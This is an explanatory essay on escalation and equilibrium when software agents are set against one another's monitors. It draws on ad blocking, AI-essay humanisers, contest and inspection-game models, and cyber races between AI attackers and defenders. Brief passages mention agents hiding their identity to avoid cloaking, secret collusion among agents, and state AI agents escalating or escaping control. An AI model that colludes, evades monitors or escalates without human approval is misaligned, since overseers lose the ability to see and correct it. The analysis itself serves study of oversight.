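# When people deploy software agents against other people's agents: escalation, stability and oversight

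## What it means to set one agent against another

Much of people's dealings with companies and public bodies now passes through software that acts for one side. Banks use it to look for fraud, employers to track work, and insurers to screen claims. The people on the other side have software too, and some use it to evade, argue with or fool the first program. Legal scholars call the result gaming, sociologists call it neutralization, and computer scientists mostly call it an arms race.

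Online advertising provides a small but complete example of one agent set against another. A reader installs an ad blocker, a browser add-on that hides a website's ads. The site's owner responds with a script that places a bait on the page, an element any blocker would remove, and checks whether it is still there. If it is gone, the reader sees a request to switch the blocker off. The blocker's developers then rewrite their software so that the script finds nothing missing. *Adblocking and Counter-Blocking* (Nithyanand, Khattak and colleagues, 2016) found such scripts on at least 6.7% of the 5,000 most popular sites. For half of the scripts, at least one of three common blocking tools already had a countermeasure.

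### The parts of a contest

The blocker is an *agent*, meaning software that acts for someone and has some freedom in how it does so. *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft note from the web's main standards body, W3C, is similarly broad and counts browsers, search engines and generative AI systems as agents of the person using them. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) defines an agent more narrowly, as something that plans and acts toward goals in complex environments with limited human input. A blocker that works from a list of rules would probably not qualify. The broad definition is more useful for comparing cases because it includes older, simpler contests, which have run long enough to have a track record.

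The reader is the blocker's *principal*, the person or organisation an agent acts for. The principal is not always obvious. A browser acts for its user, and under the W3C draft it should put the user's interests above its maker's, but the maker may also sell advertising.

The site's script is a *monitoring agent*, one that watches, scores, screens or directs other people or their agents. Once its developers have programmed it to hide from the script, the blocker is a *counter-agent*, one that someone deploys to evade, contest or mislead another party's agent. These terms describe roles rather than kinds of software, and the blocker can fill both, since it also does some monitoring when it scans a page for ads.

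*Co-adaptation* means that each side repeatedly changes its methods in response to the other's last change. It is much older than software. *A Tack in the Shoe and Taking Off the Shoe* (Marx, 2009) is named after a trick for beating lie detectors by stepping on a tack hidden in one's shoe, and the examiners' response, which was to make people take their shoes off. More recently, Ghostery, which makes an ad blocker, tells users that it "continuously ships fixes" as YouTube's detection changes. Co-adaptation becomes *escalation* only if effort, the number of moves or the harm rises from round to round. Fixes released at a steady rate, with no rise in effort or harm, are not escalation, even if headlines call the dispute a war.

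An *equilibrium* is a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. In December 2024 another blocker maker, AdBlock, was testing a feature that automatically switched the blocker off when YouTube's warning appeared, so that the video could play. This would have been an equilibrium if neither company had seen anything to gain from a further move. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, since two firms can each employ engineers indefinitely to cancel out the other's work because whichever firm stopped first would lose. Marx uses the looser phrase "moving equilibrium" for a contest in which both sides improve and neither keeps an advantage. In the stricter vocabulary, that is still co-adaptation.

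Both programs in the example run inside the reader's browser, which is part of the *host layer*, meaning the browser, operating system, app store or platform that both sides' software depends on. The owner of a host layer can settle a contest without joining it. According to Tech Times' *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (2026), Chrome 150 removes the last setting that kept an older and more powerful type of blocker working. Some readers will then go elsewhere. Hawkins (2026), in *DuckDuckGo Will Now Block YouTube Ads By Default*, reported in July that DuckDuckGo's browser now blocks those ads by default. Switching browsers for that reason is an example of *displacement*, in which a blocked activity moves to another channel instead of stopping.

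A *false alarm* occurs when a monitoring agent wrongly flags an honest person or act. YouTube evidently expects some, because its help page *Allow ads on videos that you watch*, which warns that it may block playback for people with ad blockers, also tells viewers without one how to report a mistaken warning. A *third-party cost* is harm or expense that a contest puts on people who take no part in it. 404 Media's *YouTube's 'War' on Adblockers Shows How Google Controls the Internet* describes Google's scripts breaking browsers and privacy tools. Video makers, who have no move to make either, lose advertising income when viewers block ads.

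### Evading, contesting and gaming

A counter-agent may help its principal in three quite different ways, all of them familiar from life without computers.

To *evade* is to avoid being monitored. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) gives the example of drivers, drunk or sober, who take back streets on New Year's Eve to bypass police checkpoints.

To *contest* a decision is to challenge it openly, as in an appeal. For example, an employee who tests positive for drugs may produce a prescription that explains the result. Marx lists twelve moves that people under surveillance make, from finding the hidden camera to recording the boss in return. Contesting is the one in which the person accepts the result but disputes what it means.

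A monitor can't measure health, honesty or creditworthiness directly, so it measures a stand-in, or proxy. To *game* the monitor is to change the proxy on purpose without changing the quality itself. Bambauer and Zarsky imagine a wellness scheme that scores people's health from their food purchases and fitness trackers. One member buys carrots but doesn't eat them, and straps the tracker to the dog while watching television. The member's score rises, but their health stays the same. Taking up running would not have been gaming, because it would have improved both.

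Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" broadly, to include avoidance and false reporting. A narrower definition is more useful because the remedies differ. Against evasion, the monitor's owner can look harder or in more places. For example, testers now take the temperature of urine samples, and police use laser devices that read a car's speed before the driver can brake. Looking harder does much less when someone puts a step counter on a dog, because the recorded steps are real. The owner has to change the proxy, keep it secret, add others, or switch to traits that people cannot easily alter. Contesting a decision requires a person or procedure with the authority to reverse it. It also leaves a record that an overseer can learn from, whereas evasion and gaming work best when nobody notices them.

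Some tactics fit more than one category. Students can run an AI-written essay through a "humaniser", a program that rewords the text until a detector rates it as human work. This both hides the essay's origin and exploits the detector's scoring. In June, *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (Constantin, 2026) reported that such tools were beating the detectors. By October, American universities were avoiding the detectors, according to *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026).

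Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game a decision in only a few situations, even when they know a good deal about how it works. Somebody who has no influence over the data can't game the decision. The paper is a reply to companies and governments, which often argue that they must keep their algorithms secret to prevent gaming.

### When the monitor ought to lose

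These terms do not imply that either side is in the right. A thief with a stolen card uses a counter-agent against a bank, but so does a reader against a website, a worker against an employer's tracking software, or a patient against an insurer's claims screening. It is good when the monitor beats the thief. In the other cases, whether its success is good depends on what the monitor was for and who is harmed by its mistakes.

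Bambauer and Zarsky describe two cases in which people fed false data to a monitor. Volkswagen put software into some of its cars that reported false emissions during inspections. In 2016, more than a million Facebook users "checked in" at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest, because of a rumour that police were using check-ins to identify the protesters. The methods were similar, but Volkswagen was deceiving inspectors who protect the public from air pollution, while the Facebook users were shielding strangers from the police at no gain to themselves. Marx writes that both surveillance and resistance to it can be moral or legal violations.

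Ad blocking falls somewhere in between, with reasonable arguments on both sides. YouTube treats it as a breach of its terms of service and a loss to the people who make the videos. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) treats it partly as self-defence, because ads can carry malicious software.

People also differ in their ability to game a system. Gaming takes information, time and money, so Bambauer and Zarsky expect wealthier and better-educated people to do more of it on the whole, and they suspect that observers will call it shrewd in the rich and cheating in the poor. Test preparation courses are a respectable form of gaming. Some people will not game at all because it would mean lying, so a monitor that everyone else games penalises them for honesty. All this makes a high catch rate hard to interpret. With stolen cards, the catch rate is most of what one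 wants to know, but with insurance claims it means little until somebody checks how many of the refused claims were valid.

### What AI agents change

The first change is that each move takes less effort. Traditional ad blocking depends on lists of known ad locations. The best known, EasyList, contains thousands of rules that a community of users maintains with enormous manual effort, and that work limits how often anyone makes a move. By contrast, the chatbots used by students in Chopra's report produce credible answers to almost any written assignment within seconds.

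Cheaper computation affects more than how often agents act, because some truces hold only while the next move is not worth its cost. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a version of equilibrium in which each side keeps its algorithm because no other would give it a better result after the cost of computation. If computation gets cheaper, some of these equilibria should disappear. Cheaper computation could also make some truces more stable, since cheaper monitoring may make some evasion pointless.

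AI agents also adapt faster. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) describes a cycle in computer security in which defenders detect an attack, attackers evade detection, defenders retrain their detector and attackers evade it again. It treats this cycle as a built-in feature of defences that learn from data. Attacking agents can vary their tactics at machine speed, but the need to limit false alarms slows defending agents. This asymmetry may not hold in every contest. A bank that blocks honest customers soon hears about it, but an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money at least until the patient appeals.

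Agents act at a scale no person reviews, and this seems to be the hardest change to undo. Automated page visits triggered by a user's request grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to network data cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). The person who made the request sees the answer but not the pages visited to produce it. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that the real power lies in choices the user never sees, such as which options the agent dropped and which provider it picked by default.

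Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested whether websites treat agents differently from browsers. They fetched pages from the 10,000 most popular sites twice at nearly the same moment, once as an ordinary browser and once as a visitor identical except that it gave its name as ChatGPT's page fetcher. The declared agent got the same page on 74% of sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Websites have shown search engines different pages for decades, but users who clicked through saw the real page. When an agent reads the page for them, users no longer make that check. The refusals also encourage agents to hide their identity, because an agent that gives its name honestly loses access to pages it could have had by calling itself a browser.

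Checking agents one at a time may not be enough to restore oversight. Schroeder de Witt argues that agents with private information and competing aims can produce joint behaviour, such as secret collusion, that nobody could predict from studying each agent alone. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) adds that delegating tasks to agents may speed up and enlarge conflict, for example if agents switch suppliers so often that they destabilise markets that would otherwise have reached a cooperative equilibrium. Both are arguments about what could happen, and they carry less weight than Chen and colleagues' measurements.

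### Four views of where it leads

One view is that contests between agents escalate and waste effort. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) describes a race that never converges because every solution changes the problem.

A second view is that these contests eventually settle. Storey and colleagues divided ad blocking into three smaller contests and argued that escalation ends because blockers run with higher privileges in the browser than a website's scripts do. *AdVersarial* (2018) disputed this and outlined further moves websites could make.

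A third view is that counter-agents are useful because they protect the weaker side. Kapoor and colleagues want people to have "agent advocates", which answer only to their users, before the large platforms supply everyone with agents that answer to the platforms.

The fourth view is that a contest ends only when the shared rules change. Bambauer and Zarsky note that a lottery, or a law that makes insurers ignore existing illnesses, leaves applicants with no score to game. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly concludes that when AI strengthens both those who attack banks and those who defend them, only structural measures taken in advance reduce the core of the risk.

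A person could hold one of these views about fraud and another about ad blocking, and answers to several questions would help in choosing. Does either side run out of moves worth making? Who controls the host layer, and on whose behalf? When monitored people win a round, does the gain last, or does the monitor's owner reverse it in the next update? If moves come to take little effort, do the parties work less or make more moves, and who bears the expense? Can anyone tell whose agent is acting and enforce rules against its principal? And can a human overseer still see what the agents are doing to each other in time to stop it?

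## The case that escalation feeds itself

On the first view, contests between agents escalate even when both sides act sensibly. Each side adopts better software because it would fall behind without it, and once both have it, neither is ahead. Economists made versions of this argument about lawsuits, lobbying and rival firms long before AI agents existed, and most of it also applies to agents.

### More moves for the same money

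*An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as several parties competing for a prize by spending effort or money. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that other economists had underestimated the harm done by monopolies because they left out what companies spend to get them. Alexander Graham Bell, for instance, faced 600 lawsuits in securing his telephone patent.

Suppose two companies are in dispute over a pile of invoices worth V. A move is a challenge or a reply with supporting documents, and each move costs c. The first company makes x moves, the second makes y, and they divide the money in proportion, so that the first gets a share of x/(x + y). Its gain after costs is

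V · x/(x + y) − c · x

One more move raises the first company's share by about y/(x + y)². It therefore keeps adding moves until V · y/(x + y)² = c, where the next move would cost as much as it brings in. The second company does the same sum. Since the companies are alike, they stop at the same number, and putting y = x gives V/(4x) = c, or

x = V/(4c)

Each company spends c times x, which equals V/4 whatever a move costs. With V = 100 and c = 1, each makes 25 moves and spends 25. If software agents cut the cost of a move to 0.1, each makes 250 moves and still spends 25, so the whole saving goes into sending more documents. Either way, each company receives half the prize and keeps 25 after costs.

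People outside the dispute can fare even worse. If every move also takes up 0.1 worth of somebody else's time, the total loss to third parties rises from 5 to 50. Anyone trying to oversee the dispute has 500 documents to read instead of 50.

How much the companies spend depends on how well moves convert into money. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a more general formula, which raises each company's number of moves to some power before the division. The example above uses a power of 1. At a power of 0.5, extra moves count for less and each company spends 12.5. At zero, moves count for nothing and nobody makes any. In all these cases, the cost of a move doesn't affect spending. Total spending rises with the number of contestants. At a power of 1, two contestants together spend half of the prize, while ten spend 90%.

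### Why both sides adopt

Even if the companies gain nothing when both have agents, each has a reason to use one, because a company with the only agent wins most of the prize. If each move costs it 0.1 and costs its rival 1, it wins 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, of the prize. It makes about 83 moves to its rival's 8, and each company spends about 8.

The table shows what each company keeps if adopting an agent also has a fixed cost of 5 for setting it up and checking its work. The first figure in each cell is the first company's.

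| | Second company does not adopt | Second company adopts |
|---|---|---|
| First company does not adopt | 25, 25 | 0.8, 77.6 |
| First company adopts | 77.6, 0.8 | 20, 20 |

Each company does better by adopting an agent, whether or not the other does. So both adopt and end up with 20 each, when they could have had 25 each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which the best choice for each party alone leaves all of them worse off. The dilemma arises only if the fixed cost is above zero but not too high. Above about 24, a company whose rival already had an agent would do better not to adopt one, and above about 58, neither company would adopt first.

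Corchón points out that equal rivals would all be better off if somebody banned the contest, since they spend money only to keep the chances they started with. Unequal rivals may disagree about a ban. By Corchón's formulas, a company whose moves cost less than about 41% of its rival's does better by fighting than by accepting a truce that splits the prize evenly.

Even equally matched parties may find a truce hard to arrange, because each would prefer to keep its own agent while the other gives up its agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists such commitment problems among seven factors that can make systems of interacting AI agents fail.

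The model also implies that giving the weaker company an agent helps that company but increases waste. Total spending on moves is lowest, at about 17, when only one company has an agent, because the other company mostly gives up. When the weaker company gets an agent too, its own position improves from 0.8 to 20, but total spending roughly triples, returning to 50.

All this describes a single jump, from 25 moves each to 250. For effort to keep rising from round to round, something has to keep changing, such as the cost of a move, the size of the prize or the number of contestants. With AI, cost is the most likely to keep changing. According to *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, only well-resourced organisations could once afford advanced reasoning and planning, but attackers and defenders can now both add these to their existing tools.

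### Agents with more aggressive goals than their principals

So far, each agent has had the same goals as its principal, but a principal may do better with an agent whose goals differ. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers made the argument about firms and their managers in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987) developed it in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*. An owner who cares only about profit can sometimes earn more by hiring a manager who also cares about sales, as long as the rival firm knows the manager's goals and adjusts.

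In a simple example, two firms each decide how much to produce. The market price starts 12 above the cost of making a unit and falls by 1 for every unit either firm makes. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, each earns 12 − q₁ − q₂ per unit. When both managers simply maximise profit, each firm makes 4 units and earns 4 on each, for a profit of 16.

Now the first owner tells the manager to act as if each unit cost 3 less than it really does. The manager raises output to 6, and the rival responds by cutting its output to 3. The margin falls to 3, but the first firm's profit rises to 18 while the rival's drops to 9.

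The second owner can do the same. In equilibrium, each manager ignores 2.4 of the true cost of a unit. Each firm makes 4.8 units and earns 2.4 on each, for a profit of 11.52 instead of 16. Neither owner goes back to plain profit-seeking, because an owner who did so alone would earn only 10.24.

The same thing could happen with AI agents. A company could instruct its agent to pursue every disputed invoice, even those that cost more to pursue than they are worth. A supplier who knew this might give in early. But if the supplier's agent had the same instruction, both companies would pay for arguments that neither wanted.

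In the market example, at least buyers gain, because they get more goods at a lower price. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that delegation moves firms that compete on quantity closer to perfect competition. In a dispute over invoices, there is no third party who benefits in the way buyers do.

The standard reply is that the result reverses when firms compete on price. If one firm raises its price, the other can profitably raise its own, so owners want managers who compete less aggressively than the owners would. Suppose each firm sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and has no costs. If both managers simply maximize profit, each firm earns 32. If each owner instead gives its manager the best instruction, which is to act as if each unit costs about 0.55 to make, both firms charge more and each earns about 33.3. Sklivas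 found that delegation under price competition makes firms behave more as if they were colluding.

Whether delegation leads to escalation therefore depends on how the rival responds to aggression. A principal gains from an aggressive agent if the rival backs down, but does better with a gentler one if the rival responds aggressively too.

The contest over invoices is somewhere in between. Corchón shows that the best reply to a rival's effort first rises and then falls as that effort grows. An even contest is at the turning point, where a slightly more aggressive agent would hardly change what its rival does, so a principal gains nothing from giving its agent more aggressive goals. The stronger side in an uneven contest does gain, because its rival gives up sooner. The two arguments therefore support each other less than they first appear to, since moves that take little effort explain why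 equals both fight so hard, while aggressive goals make sense mainly for a party that is already ahead.

The rival also has to see the agent's goal and believe that it will last. This is hard to achieve with software, because a company can announce that its agent never settles and change the instruction the same evening. Fershtman and Judd found that owners distort their managers' goals less when costs are uncertain. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini found that the dilemma can disappear when owners have to bargain with managers over their contracts. Software doesn't bargain over its contract, so companies that use software agents probably can't escape the dilemma this way.

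Evidence on how delegation changes behaviour is mixed. The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* cites behavioural experiments in which delegating to constrained autonomous agents was beneficial, but also several studies in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

### When attack and defence build up over time

The last chapter of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) extends the argument by modelling a race over time between a cyber attacker and a defender such as a bank. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity. In their model, the attacker builds up capability through investment, and that capability grows more slowly when there is less worth attacking.

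The defender has three tools. Detection has to keep pace with the attacker, so the defender must keep working on it. Hardening builds up lasting protection, although a more capable attacker keeps finding new openings in it. Deletion removes a dangerous function, such as an agent's power to make irrevocable payments. The defender only has to do this once, and it works against every future attacker, however capable, because the function is no longer there to exploit.

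If the attacker's capability grows at a rate g and the defender discounts future costs at a rate r, the total cost of detection is proportional to 1/(r − g). In Nagaraj and Lee's example, r is 10% a year. Detection then costs 5 if the attacker isn't growing, 8 if it grows by 3.75% a year and 50 if it grows by 9%. Deletion costs 2 in every case. When they say that the attacker's advantage compounds, they mean that the faster attackers improve, the more detection costs the defender. In this model, detection does not prevent irreversible harm.

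The paper slightly overstates one result. Its example has a budget of 8, and it claims that no finite budget can keep reversible harm in check once the attacker's growth rate passes 3.75%. By its own formula, a larger budget would be enough as long as that rate stays below the discount rate.

Even in this model, escalation is only one of two possible outcomes. The danger grows without limit if a strong attacker initially faces weak protection, because the protection wears away. If the attacker starts weak and protection starts strong, the attacker's capability shrinks and the danger fades towards zero. The outcome depends on this starting position and on how quickly the defender can harden systems compared with how quickly a more capable attacker opens new weaknesses. Hardening also makes attacking less worthwhile, and in a separate calculation it reduced the attacker's optimal investment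 by 98%.

These results depend heavily on their assumptions. The claim that detection cannot stop irreversible harm follows from a premise in earlier chapters, that review can't intercept an irreversible action. This may be reasonable for a payment that nobody can call back, but it is much less so for a refused insurance claim or a blocked video, which somebody can put right, though late. The advantage of hardening over detection grows without bound only if a more capable attacker opens no new weaknesses; otherwise it levels off.

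The assumption I would question first, if this were a forecast, concerns the defender, whose own capability does not grow as a separate stock.

Banks are getting AI tools too. If the price of each unit of detection fell as fast as the attacker's capability grew, the two would cancel out and detection would cost 5 at any growth rate. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that they leave out banks' AI tools, and they describe their numbers as illustrative and the attacker's growth rate as the most important unknown.

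*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* gives a less formal reason to expect attackers to stay ahead: an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. But it concludes that agentic AI doesn't inherently favour either side, and that defenders can do well by limiting damage and recovering quickly.

### Spirals between states

The stakes are highest when states deploy the agents. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine two states that use AI agents for cyber attack and defence. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it into more networks. The defending agent learns that active defence, which can mean targeting the attacker's own systems, works better than blocking alone. Each gives the other a reason to escalate, which could lead to a spiral of attacks with real-world consequences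 that neither government chose.

Whether such a spiral continues depends on how strongly each side reacts. Nagaraj and Lee trace their equations to Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race model, in which each side arms in response to the other's weapons but is held back by the cost of its own. Suppose each side answers an increase of 10 in the other's attacks with an increase of 8 in its own. The next increase is 6.4, then about 5, and together the increases never add up to more than 50. If each side instead answers 10 with 11, the increases keep getting larger. The SIPRI scenario could happen only if each side answers an increase with a larger one and governments let their agents strike back without asking permission.

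The essay offers no data on either point, and it predicts a spiral only where human oversight and procedures for managing escalation are missing. Its precedent is the flash crash of 2010, when interacting trading algorithms contributed to a fall in US share prices that cost about a trillion dollars. The crash shows how fast such interactions can be, but it lasted 15 minutes, and the algorithms were trading rather than attacking each other.

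*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) focuses more on the risk that states lose control of such agents or that rogue actors obtain them. It treats their development as inevitable and recommends, among other things, backup systems that don't depend on computers. These backups would limit the damage from escalation even if nobody managed to stop it.

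### What would count for and against this view

The contest model makes the most testable predictions. If each move costs both sides a tenth as much, the number of moves should rise about tenfold, while total spending and each side's share of the prize should stay roughly the same. Automated exchanges between hospitals and insurers are a good place to test this, because both sides argue over the same bills.

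A rise in the number of moves would not by itself show waste, because cheap software also lets people make good claims that they would once have dropped as too much trouble. To tell waste from gain, one would need to know whether the extra moves change who gets paid, and whether those changes are correct.

The view that escalation feeds itself would be weaker if spending fell along with the cost of a move, or if one side kept a lasting lead after both had adopted agents. It would also be weaker if organisations without agents did about as well as those with them, since the prisoner's dilemma depends on holdouts losing badly. The delegation argument would look weak if principals mostly gave their agents gentler goals than their own, or hid those goals from their rivals.

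A jump in activity followed by a plateau would be harder to interpret. It would count against a spiral, in which each response should be at least as large as the one before. But it would fit the contest model well if costs had stopped falling, and it would also fit the inspection game, a model in which cheating and checking settle at steady rates.

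## The case that these contests settle

On the second view, contests between agents settle into a routine of some cheating and some checking, which neither side has much reason to change. Most of the theory behind this view comes from the *inspection game*, a model that grew out of arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who can examine only a limited number of items, such as products from a factory line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. He also allowed for tampering that makes a violation harder to detect. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, describe how the subject spread from disarmament to other fields where someone has to check that others obey the rules.

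Public transport shows why the outcome is a mixture. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and they would collect no fines. If nobody checked, many passengers would stop paying. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calculated the balance for Munich. A passenger who thinks only about money is indifferent between paying and dodging the fare when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, that means checking one trip in 20. Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the formula.

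### Where cheating and checking come to rest

Suppose a person gains b from a violation that goes unseen and loses p if the monitor catches it. The monitor spends c on each inspection, which catches a violation with probability d, and loses L for each violation that gets through. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives the unique equilibrium of a very similar game.

If the monitor inspects a share q of people, it catches a violator with probability qd. The violator's average gain is therefore

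b(1 − qd) − p · qd = b − qd(b + p)

If this is above zero, everyone violates, and if it is below zero, nobody does. Honest and dishonest people can coexist only where it is exactly zero, which gives

q = b/(d(b + p))

The monitor does a similar sum. If a share v of people violate, an inspection saves it v · d · L on average. It has no reason to inspect more or less when that saving equals the cost of an inspection, so

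v = c/(dL)

Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's stakes rather than its own. The violator's gain and penalty don't affect the violation rate, and the monitor's costs don't affect the inspection rate.

The table shows the results for b = 10, p = 40, c = 1 and L = 20. The last column adds the cost of inspections to the losses from violations that get through.

| Chance that an inspection catches a violation (d) | Share inspected | Share violating | Monitor's cost per person |
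|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 10% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 25% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 19 |

A counter-agent that halves the chance of detection doubles both inspections and violations. The monitor is worse off, but the contest settles again at the new rates, so better evasion does not have to lead to endless escalation.

This holds only down to d = 0.2, where the monitor inspects everyone. If detection gets any worse, people gain by violating even when they know they will be inspected, and the share of violators jumps from a quarter to 100%. A contest can therefore look settled when it is close to collapse. An inspection rate near 100% is a better warning sign than the share of violators.

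### What moves the resting point

In the dispute over invoices, lowering the cost of a move only led to more moves. Here, lowering the cost of an inspection reduces both violations and the monitor's spending. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.1, violations fall from 5% to 0.5%. The monitor still inspects 20% of people, so its spending on inspections falls by nine tenths. The models differ because the companies divide a prize according to effort, whereas a monitor has no reason to inspect more once people no longer gain from violating.

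AI could also help the violators. Suppose it halves both the cost of an inspection and its chance of success. Violations stay at 5% and the monitor spends as much as before, because both depend only on the ratio c/d, the cost of an inspection divided by its chance of success. But the monitor now inspects 40% of people instead of 20%, so honest people are inspected twice as often, a change that wouldn't appear in the monitor's accounts.

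Some monitors get several chances to catch the same violation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 data controls each year and spots 80% of the faults in them. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one year, but about 69% over three years if the fault stays in place. According to the book, automated checks should raise the detection rate at almost no extra cost. They should help most against violations that leave a lasting trace, and much less against a payment that is over in a second.

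Raising the penalty p from 40 to 90 leaves violations at 5%, because the monitor responds by cutting its inspection rate from 20% to 10%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that checks its work, where a larger penalty for the solver reduces auditing but doesn't make the solver behave better. Heavier penalties do reduce violations near the point of collapse. At d = 0.15, a penalty of 40 deters nobody, but a penalty of 90 brings violations down to 33%.

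People only partly follow this logic. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play the game in a laboratory in Leipzig. Some could steal 5 points from each other, and the others could pay to inspect them. The model predicted that raising the penalty from 6 points to 25 would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. Both fell, and theft fell by more. The model was more accurate about the effect of inspectors' incentives. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, found in an experiment with 200 people that better rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the model predicts, but also increased inspections, which the model does not predict.

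Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are imperfect strategists. If so, software that calculates better than people might bring behaviour closer to the model, and penalties would then deter less. Nobody in these experiments used software to decide, so this is only a guess.

A monitor can also do better by committing in advance. In the example with d = 1, suppose everyone believes the monitor's promise to inspect 21% of people. A violator would then lose 0.5 on average, so nobody who calculated this would violate, and the monitor would spend 0.21 per person instead of losing 1. This is called inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that it also works when an inspector has to spread a few inspections over a longer period. In that game, the violator behaves legally as long as any inspections remain.

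The promise to inspect is hard to keep because a monitor that sees no violations will want to save money. Patience may be enough to solve this problem. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) found that when offenders do not look ahead, an inspector who does performs as well as one who can make a binding commitment.

In 1997 Munich's city treasurer objected that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, when in equilibrium they would break even. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognise the inspectors and slip away, in which case evasion would explain the shortfall. But inspectors who deterred every dodger would collect no fines, so the loss might equally mean that the checks were discouraging fare dodging.

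### Why evasion might run out

So far d has been fixed, but people deploy counter-agents to lower it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, Nagaraj and Lee raise this problem with their own earlier chapters and call a contest between fixed capabilities a snapshot of a race.

The best reply is that evasion also has a cost, and at some point violators will stop paying it. Suppose each halving of the chance of detection costs a violator 3. At the first resting point, with 20% of people inspected, the risk of getting caught costs a violator 10 on average, counting both the penalty and the lost gain. The first halving saves 5 of that, so violators buy it, and the monitor responds by inspecting 28% of people. A second halving then saves 3.5, so violators buy that too, and the monitor raises inspections to 32%. A third would save only 2, so nobody buys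 it, and the contest stops with 20% of people violating.

Each step saves less than the last because a violator who has already paid for evasion has less profit left to protect. This is true even if every step costs the same, though in practice later steps will often cost more because people use the easy tricks first.

But if each halving costs 1 instead of 3, the third halving makes violating profitable even when the monitor inspects everybody, and deterrence collapses. Cheap AI could lower costs enough for this to happen. Software also costs a lot to write but almost nothing to copy, so the price per user falls as a counter-agent spreads. The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because the monitor can't improve its detection in response.

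*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models a contest in which both sides can improve. In its simulations, automated "baiters" pose as victims to collect information about scammers, while the scammers act as the monitors and try to screen them out. When only the baiters got better at imitating victims, the measure of intelligence collected rose from 22.9% to 51.8%. When the scammers improved as well, it rose only to 36.7%. Scammers' profits changed much less. The study calculated a new equilibrium for each pair of abilities, so it shows how far the equilibrium moves but assumes there is one.

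Contests may also settle because some things are hard to disguise. A thief with a stolen card eventually has to take something of value, however ordinary the purchase looks. *Whetstones* (2026) studied a contest between adaptive malware and a detector that learns normal behaviour. Detection stayed at about 93% however the attacker adapted, because the detector looked for departures from normal behaviour and did not need to recognise each new attack. Each further disguise also left new traces, so it helped the attacker less.

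This is one system, and even there a limit that looked firm held only when combined with another check. The argument also works best when honest behaviour is fairly uniform. Honest insurance claims and student essays vary widely, so a dishonest one can pass as normal more easily. Storey and colleagues argue similarly that ad blocking divides into three bounded contests, and their argument depends on what each side can hide inside a browser.

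The monitor may also accept some loss. At a violation rate of 5%, one more inspection costs 1 and saves 1, so trying to eliminate the remaining violations would lose money. Banks have accepted some card fraud for decades, so card payments are one place to check whether such losses hold steady.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a race between AI attackers and defenders that settles into the same steady state whether the two sides begin with heavy investment, light investment or unequal positions. The proof assumes that there is only one such state and that neither side's response can grow without limit, and these assumptions are much of what a sceptic would dispute. It also covers only one line of attack, while a real attacker who is losing on one can try another.

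### Learning that goes round in circles

Even if a resting point exists, people and programs that learn from experience may never reach it. For example, when many people cheat, inspections catch more of them and become more common. Cheating then falls, inspectors check less often, and cheating starts to rise again.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) shows that this cycle continues forever without shrinking in a very large population whose members copy their more successful peers. The problem extends beyond copying. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that a common family of learning methods keeps returning close to its starting point in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and the equilibrium is mixed.

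Defenders of the view that these contests settle can answer that the averages still do. Over a full cycle in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, the average rates of crime and inspection exactly equal the equilibrium rates. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) reaches a similar result for a class of games whose payoffs change as the players adapt. The players never stop changing their strategies, but their average behaviour and payoffs approach those of the equilibrium.

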